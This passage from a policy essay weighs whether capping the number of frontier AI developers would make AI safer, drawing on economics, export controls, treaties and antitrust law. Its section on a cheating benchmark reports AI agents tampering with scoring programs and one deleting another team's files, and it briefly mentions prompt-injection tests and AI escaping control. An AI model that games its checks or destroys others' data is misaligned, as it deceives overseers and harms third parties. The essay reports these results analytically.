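The threat of closure is less credible when there are few developers. A government that depended on two developers might hesitate to shut one down after a serious accident, much as governments have rescued banks they considered too big to fail. In the earlier example, the bank that paid 4% stood to gain $3.9 million from gambling, against an expected loss of $5.4 million. If its owners think there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue it and leave them their later profits, the expected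 loss falls to $2.7 million and they gamble. A cap on developers could therefore make each licence more valuable but less likely to be lost.

Charter value also gives a struggling licence holder less reason to avoid risk than a successful one, because owners who expect to fail anyway have few future profits to protect. Even a valuable licence may not produce as much care as the public would want, because others bear part of the loss when a gamble fails, as with deposit insurance.

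### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

In many places drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The state restricted what garages charged, so they could not compete freely on price, but they could compete illegally by passing cars that should have failed.

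Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. The number of competitors was not random, and drivers in crowded areas might own cleaner cars, which would also raise pass rates. But garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. This gave them a reason to be lenient, and it fits the explanation that competition led them to pass cars that should have failed. Newcomers used leniency to win business.

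In vehicle emissions testing, the driver and the garage both gain from a false pass, while other people breathe the pollution. An AI developer is in a similar position if its customers want a model that will help with anything and the risks fall on other people. Companies that test AI models are a closer comparison. Anthropic's draft bill would require independent safety assessments, and if developers could choose and pay their assessors, more competition among assessors might make the assessments easier to pass.

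A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a new system for auditing pollution. Under the old system, factories hired and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The new system did not reduce the number of auditors or factories.

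### Nuclear plants that had to earn their money

Competition had the opposite result for American nuclear power. From 1999, utilities with regulated prices sold about half the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with ones that stayed with utilities and found that the sold reactors became safer after the sale, even though they produced more electricity. She measured safety using records of events such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

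One likely reason is that a nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day of an unplanned outage. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers even when a reactor ran badly, so the sale gave managers a stronger reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. Federal inspectors continued to work at every plant.

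The sales do not show that a larger number of operators is safer. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the industry consolidated during the same period, until three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity. Companies with many reactors could share staff and experience across them. Exposure to market prices rose while the number of operators fell, and either change could have improved safety. Hausman's records also cover mostly small incidents. A plant could become better at avoiding shutdowns without becoming less likely to melt down, although the two risks share some causes.

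### Harms that customers notice and harms they don't

The garages and the reactors differ in who bears the harm when safety is poor. Suppose a precaution costs a company 2 per customer and prevents harm worth 10. If customers take 3 of that harm into account, they will pay for the precaution, and competition encourages it. If they take only 1 into account, a competitor can win them over by dropping the precaution and cutting its price. The other 9 falls on people outside the sale, or on customers who learn about the danger too late.

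A company with no competitors could afford the precaution in the second case, because customers would have nowhere else to go. But it would still save 2 by dropping the precaution. Having fewer rivals makes it easier for a company to be careful, but the company still needs some other reason to do so, such as an inspector, liability for the damage or its owners' own concern.

AI systems can harm both their users and other people. Competition should push developers to fix an agent that deletes its user's files, but the same user has little reason to pay more for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a pathogen. Some faults fall between these cases because customers would dislike them but might not notice them, such as an agent faking its results. Public tests can reveal some of these faults to customers without changing the number of developers.

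### What AI company employees report

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development in case the world ever needs them, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

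Their explanation was that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduced the full text when it had 1,224 signatures, along with comments from signatories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk.

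The signatories have seen the pressure from inside, so it would be odd to dismiss their reports, but they are a self-selected group. One early count that thezvi reproduced, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, put them at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Employees may also find it easier to blame competition than their own company's choices.

The statement does not compare a market with few developers to one with many. If anything, it counts against a limit of three developers, because the signatories describe intense pressure in a market that already has only three or four leaders. If that pressure comes from the other leaders or from China, removing the developers behind them would leave most of it in place.

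### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Some companies account for competitive pressure in their safety policies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce any change publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

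The clause was still part of OpenAI's policy in the autumn of 2026. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version of the policy was coming, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 framework to classify Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research or customers.

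Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Anthropic dropped the policy's core pledge, which set out when it would refuse to train a model, in February 2026.

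Clauses of this kind allow developers to lower their standards if one rival is careless. A larger field is more likely to include a careless developer, which is a reason to keep it small, but a law requiring the safeguard from everyone would remove the trigger however many developers there were. The clauses also don't require a company to lower its standards. They are good evidence that developers expect rivals to affect how cautious they are, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect has been.

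### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how AI models behave when they could cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using.

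| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. These estimates are rough. Faisal notes that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. That range is far too narrow to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

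Google's two models, at 8.0% and 62.8%, differ much more than the best models from Google and OpenAI do. Google faced much the same competitors with both, so the number of competitors is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and better training may partly explain the improvement since then. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber tasks. The Decoder quotes AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model".

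A rough calculation shows how much it could matter which companies a limit kept. If people equally used the lowest-scoring model in the table from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the average cheating rate would be about 16%. Going from four developers to three would lower the average to 4.3% if xAI were removed, but raise it to 21% if OpenAI were removed.

Choosing the safest companies would also be difficult, because the ranking depends on the test. Another of Gray Swan's tests measures how often attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). A regulator that admitted developers on their cheating scores alone might exclude the developer whose models best resist this kind of attack.

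### Why nobody can yet isolate the number of rivals

All 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison come from the same market at roughly the same time. Their developers differ in size, methods and customers, but no one can test the same companies in a second market with, say, ten leading developers. Comparing developers can therefore show which are more careful, but not how careful they would be with fewer rivals.

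Rising capability can confound comparisons over time. More capable AI attracts more investment and more developers, and it also gives models new ways to cheat, so greater capability alone could explain a rise in both the number of developers and the amount of cheating. The tests also change. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that three earlier OpenAI models cheated in between 11.4% and 14.1% of 475 runs each in AISI's cyber tests. The difference between those rates and Gray Swan's 0.8% for a newer model can't be read as progress, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may miss some cases.

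Attitudes to safety can also affect the number of firms. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. A researcher who only counted companies might credit or blame Anthropic's entry for attitudes that existed before it.

A better study would use a change in the number of competitors that was unrelated to their safety, as Carlson and colleagues did with the census. The closest event in AI so far was in June 2026, when export controls took Anthropic's two leading models off the market until July. Researchers could check whether OpenAI and Google tested their next models for longer while those models were unavailable. But the withdrawal lasted only weeks, everyone could expect Anthropic's models to return, and the other developers now had reason to worry that the government might withdraw their models too.

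## Would a limit in one country reduce the number worldwide?

An American law could stop Meta or Amazon from training frontier models, but it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. How much it would ease competition worldwide depends on how many capable developers it does not cover and how close they are to the frontier.

The race formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a domestic limit's benefit is lost when foreign developers are also racing. With m = 2 and e = 1, cutting the number of domestic developers from four to two lowers the risk of disaster from 61% to 42% if nobody else is racing. If two foreign developers are racing as well, the same limit reduces the total from six to four, and the risk falls only from 72% to 61%. The benefit shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 10, and it disappears if both excluded developers carry on abroad.

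| Situation | Domestic developers | Foreign developers | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no foreign rivals | 4 | 0 | 61% |
| Limit of two, no foreign rivals | 2 | 0 | 42% |
| No limit, two foreign rivals | 4 | 2 | 72% |
| Limit of two, two foreign rivals | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| Same, and one excluded developer moves abroad | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Same, and both excluded developers move abroad | 2 | 4 | 72% |

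The table gives each foreign developer the same chance of finishing first as a domestic one. If foreign developers usually trail, a domestic limit achieves more than these figures suggest.

The formula also uses the same enmity for every pair of rivals, although a government may fear a foreign victory far more than one company fears losing to another. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.6, a domestic rival has 1.3 with enmity of 0.5, and a foreign rival has 1.2 with enmity of 1. By the earlier rule (lead divided by enmity), competition with the domestic rival would limit the leader's safety level to 0.6 (0.3/0.5), but competition with the foreign rival limits it to 0.4 (0.4/1), so the risk is 60%. Shutting down the domestic rival leaves the risk at 60%, even though that company was in second place.

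### How far behind Chinese developers are

On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the public frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index that compares models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level in early September, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

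Other measurements give a longer lag. In May CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, including two that the developers could not have trained on. Britain's AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap may be greater in hacking. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. But CAISI's cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is weakly supported, because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

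A range of three to eight months seems reasonable. The true gap may be at the upper end because Raschka compares only publicly available models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, about three months more than Moonshot's Kimi. A law that stopped smaller American companies from publishing weights would therefore do little to keep capable models away from criminals, who could download Kimi instead.

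A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the same six-month lag leaves the developer with 25%, and the leader's economic and military advantage is much larger.

Faster doubling does not give the leader more time. If the American companies stopped for six months and a follower six months behind kept going, the follower would catch up whether capability doubled every year or every three months. With faster doubling, the leaders would give up a larger advantage by waiting.

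### What a merger would do to the race with China

In comparing one Western project with several, Forethought treats the size of America's lead as the main influence on how hard the United States races China. A country that is far ahead has time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, so speeding up early could reduce racing later. A merged project would pool the West's chips, which might lengthen the lead.

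China could respond to an American merger by merging its own projects, and it might do so faster. Suppose the United States starts six months ahead and merging makes it 25% faster, so that it makes 15 months of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. If China continues at the old pace, the American lead grows to nine months. But if the merger prompts China to go 50% faster, China makes 18 months of progress in that year and the lead shrinks to three months.

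The merged project might also be slower than the separate projects would have been. Forethought mentions bureaucracy, the loss of competing ideas, and Chinese attempts to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

Forethought also expects China to try harder to steal a merged project's weights, which could cancel out a longer lead. If theft wipes out the whole lead, a nine-month lead with a 40% chance of theft and a six-month lead with a 10% chance both average 5.4 months.

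Politics could prevent the United States from using whatever lead it had. A government that had merged its developers to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause when it was close to winning. President Trump already says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as a sign of how far the idea of a race has spread in Washington. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into one.

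Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. It does not claim to know the net effect, because it depends on how much pooling chips would speed up the American project, how strongly China would react and how much security would improve. Forethought thinks its guess could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond.

These arguments apply mostly to a full merger. A cap that only kept newcomers out would pool few chips and be much less provocative, so it would probably have little effect on the race with China in either direction.

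### Chip controls as a limit on foreign developers

American export controls on chips are the closest thing to a limit on the number of developers abroad. They set no quota, but a country with fewer chips can support fewer frontier developers. If a frontier developer needed the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a country with 2 million could support four. If it lost a third of those chips, it could support only two.

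China probably has somewhat more than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and Western cloud access, and 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese companies do with them. The analysts did not share their numbers with each other until both estimates were finished, though they admit both could be wrong by similar amounts.

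A large part of China's supply got past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

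On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking the company's chips abroad, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, The Straits Times, 2026). Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but did not get a number. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

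Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The controls still do not ban sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, a gap that McGuire points out.

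The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and a new rule could push the launch into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

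Neither company has stopped building frontier models despite these delays. Z.AI released a smaller model in the meantime and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. These cases are much clearer evidence that export controls slow foreign development than that they limit the number of developers.

Part of Z.AI's delay came from OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation to make up for the chips they could not get. Export controls on hardware do not restrict distillation, but the American companies can make it harder.

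Chinese chip makers cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. But scarcity might lead Beijing to give most of the country's chips to one developer. China would then have fewer frontier developers, but the favored one might be a closer rival to the American leader than any Chinese developer is today. In the race model, a closer rival makes the leader less careful.

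### How allies might respond

A limit that reserved frontier AI for a few American companies would also shut out friendly countries. Forethought's plan for an international project lists ways they could retaliate. Countries that make essential chip equipment could withhold it from the United States or threaten to supply China. Others could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it.

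Other countries could also build a rival. Forethought calls this an "Airbus for AGI", after the company that France, Germany, Spain and Britain created partly to avoid depending on an American monopoly in airliners. Airbus now has most of that market. An AI equivalent would add a developer, and its sponsors might threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the weights to China. Forethought accepts that governments are far from making such threats today, but thinks the threats would become more plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close and that missing out would leave them powerless.

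So far allies have mostly complained, and their complaints were enough to change US policy. After protests from partner governments and industry, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. The new licences apply to five additional countries instead of most of the world.

The United States may soon need more help from its allies. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. It would ban exports to China of certain chip-making machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. The Dutch government would have less reason to cooperate if it felt shut out of frontier AI.

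An excluded American developer might not need a foreign sponsor. The November rule exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States from the new licences for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. If a cap covered only training in the United States, an excluded company could build its data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the cap to American companies wherever they trained, and a company could still try to move its headquarters.

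### A limit agreed between states

An agreement that included China would avoid many of these problems. Forethought's draft treaty invites China to join, though not as a founding member. Members would need approval for training runs above 10^27 computing operations and would have to accept oversight to verify that a model was not learning to automate AI research. Non-members that ignored the threshold would lose all AI-related trade with members.

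Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were computing. The smuggling estimates show how hard it is to count the chips. Indictments and press reports have already traced about 300,000 to China. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 300,000 H100s would complete 10^27 operations in a little over three months, so inspectors who missed that many could miss a forbidden training run. But someone would first have to gather the chips in one place or link several sites, and the chips would draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which is much harder to hide than a shipment of chips.

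The threshold would also have to fall over time. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a developer could do with 1.25 × 10^26 operations what once took 10^27. The same 300,000 chips could finish that training in about 12 days. Forethought would let the project adjust the threshold, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

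Inspectors who counted operations would still not know what a model can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead even if neither had cheated. Rendall and colleagues also think that advanced AI might help monitor an agreement, though each side would have to trust that AI.

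A treaty that limited the number of developers would be especially hard to check, because a government could declare three laboratories to be one project and let them work as before. Inspectors can more easily verify a limit on large training runs, which restrains any developer regardless of how laboratories are grouped.

Governments would also need a way to respond to cheating. Forethought proposes shared shutdown switches but doubts that the United States would accept them. In a milder version, each country would own part of the project's chips and could destroy its own share if it thought the others had broken the terms.

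### When the leaders build the most dangerous systems

A domestic limit can still reduce the risk substantially if all the developers near the front are in one country. In the example with three rivals, moving the foreign developer from 1.2 to 0.8 doubles the leader's advantage over it to 0.8. The domestic rival, rather than the foreign one, then limits the leader's safety level to 0.6. Removing the domestic rival would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.8, which cuts the risk from 40% to 20%.

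The present market looks more like this second case, since the three leaders are all American. Chinese developers also depend partly on distilling American models, so if the leaders slowed down or kept their best models private, some of the followers would probably slow down too.

To get this benefit, however, the government would have to remove one of the leaders or merge two of them. Barring American newcomers would not be enough, because a company such as Amazon is currently behind both the three leaders and Moonshot. The leaders could also slow down only for about as long as their lead, which is three months by Raschka's measure and eight months by CAISI's.

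The value of those months depends on the danger. If the main fear is that the world's most advanced system will escape human control, a limit on American developers covers the companies most likely to build it. If the fear is that someone will use a model to hack a power grid or make a pathogen, an open-weight model from abroad could create the same danger a few months later. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public, longer than the three to eight months a limit might gain.

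## Can developers coordinate on safety without shutting out newcomers?

The case for having few developers assumes that a small group can agree to be careful and a large, open one cannot. If developers can cooperate on safety while newcomers remain free to enter, there is much less reason to limit their number. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity made a race among five developers nearly as safe as a race between two. Felstead argues that cooperating on safety would reduce hostility between developers. In autumn 2026, the leading American companies tried to start cooperating on the pace of development, and the dispute that followed is the best test so far of whether they can do so without protecting themselves from competition.

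### A waiver for conversations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least let them talk. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that officials would not have to take part in the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

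Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly supported the essay the same day. Two days later, Altman disagreed about the waiver, writing that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

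Amodei and Altman could both be right, depending on what the companies discuss. The companies can probably write a common safety test without a waiver, but a promise that all of them will stop when one model fails it looks like a restriction of output. Amodei's wording does not make clear which of these the waiver would cover. A waiver for conversations would protect the companies while they negotiated a slowdown, but the slowdown could still be challenged. If the waiver covered the slowdown too, it would no longer be narrow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown from both Congress and federal regulators. The regulators could not provide all of that, because customers could still sue even if an agency promised not to.

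The administration's accusation of "moat-digging" meant that the leading developers wanted to protect their position. President Trump made a different objection, asking why they would want regulation that, strongly applied, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation that bankrupted them would not protect their position. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

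Amodei's next essay asked for laws instead of permission. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) dates it to 30 November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposals, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Terry reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of these measures, and that the proposals were received coolly outside the company. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage.

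The September essay's proposal would have slowed only the companies that chose to take part, while the November essay's would bind every developer the law covered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes for granted "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and argues about how they should build it. The five principles don't cap that number. But a law that applies to everybody can still deter newcomers if they find it harder to obey than the leaders do.

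### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages.

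Their theory of harm is that subscribers get less for their money when models improve more slowly. If an agreement delayed a better model by six months, and the improvement were worth $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, they would lose $300 million in total, and triple damages would come to $900 million. Sums like these help explain why company lawyers are cautious even when they think a claim is weak.

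The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails or secret minutes. It says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. According to Stan, it also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. This gives other executives a reason not to ask for permission publicly, and if they didn't, outsiders would find it harder to follow cooperation on safety.

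The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. An executive who praises a rival's essay has not obviously promised anything, and Lehane's statement shows that three of the companies were working together but doesn't show that they had agreed to slow down. Any delay may also be hard to prove, since the companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn. A class action of this size usually takes years to reach a jury.

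The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That leaves developers two lawful ways to slow down, alone or under a law. Slowing down alone is unattractive for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, as the AI employees who signed the July statement pointed out.

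According to Huamani, the plaintiffs complain that four large companies harmed their own customers by agreeing to slow down and compete less hard with one another. A company outside the agreement, such as Meta, would gain if those four slowed down. A judge could therefore find the agreement illegal without deciding that it kept anyone out of the market.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

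Congress was already considering an antitrust exemption when Amodei asked for one. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which set it aside without a vote but let senators take it up later. Schiff and Banks also introduced the exemption as a separate bill on 23 July. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

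The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help each other with defined security risks. These include theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself dangerously. The act would also let companies make agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, if the only purpose was to reduce one of those risks. The companies would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.

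The amendment was more cautious about delays than the bill published ten days later. It protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the bill protects the agreement to delay itself. Amodei's request for a waiver left unclear whether it would cover such an agreement. If the bill had been law in September, the four companies could have used it as a defence against their subscribers, provided they had notified the Justice Department first and could prove their purpose.

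*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention agreements to delay. The sponsors say the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts, but those prohibitions apply only to the part on sharing information, and the part on delays has no such list.

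This omission means that the bill might cover agreements to keep newcomers out. Suppose three leading developers decided that a newcomer's model was likely to help terrorists make a pathogen, and agreed not to supply the newcomer with computing power. They could describe this as limiting the development of AI for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The bill's purpose test would stop companies that mainly wanted the newcomer's customers, but not companies that sincerely believed the world would be safer with fewer developers, which is the belief behind intended entrenchment.

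A court might still reject their defence, because courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly. But the bill's other protections would not help the newcomer much. The companies have to give notice but do not need approval, so they could act the same day. The Justice Department must keep the notice secret, so the newcomer might never see it. And if the companies proved their purpose, the department could stop an agreement that harmed competition only by showing that it would probably increase security risks overall.

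Congress could close this gap by applying the ban on boycotts to both parts and allowing companies to limit only their own models. Developers could then slow down together without gaining power over outsiders. The change would reduce safety only slightly, unless the safety came from keeping newcomers out.

The first part could affect newcomers in a smaller way. Developers might share lists of accounts they suspect of distillation. If one developer listed a start-up by mistake, the start-up could lose access to several leading models at once. The ban on boycotts would apply, but the start-up would have to find out why it had lost access before it could complain. The bill also does not require companies that share information to include anyone else.

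### What antitrust law deters

Schnabel and Crane defend the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. They accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation, but see fear of antitrust law as a central obstacle.

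Their best evidence is testimony about distillation from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. He also said distillation had helped narrow the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six.

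Sharing information might not be enough to stop distillation. If three companies have equally good models and two of them restrict access to trusted customers, a Chinese developer can still distil the third company's model. All three therefore need to restrict access together, which could look like an illegal limit on output. In this case, the leaders have a reason to include newcomers, because any developer with a model worth distilling can undermine the arrangement by staying out.

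Safety testing provides weaker evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models they had already released. The companies may have avoided testing each other's unreleased models because of antitrust concerns, or because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

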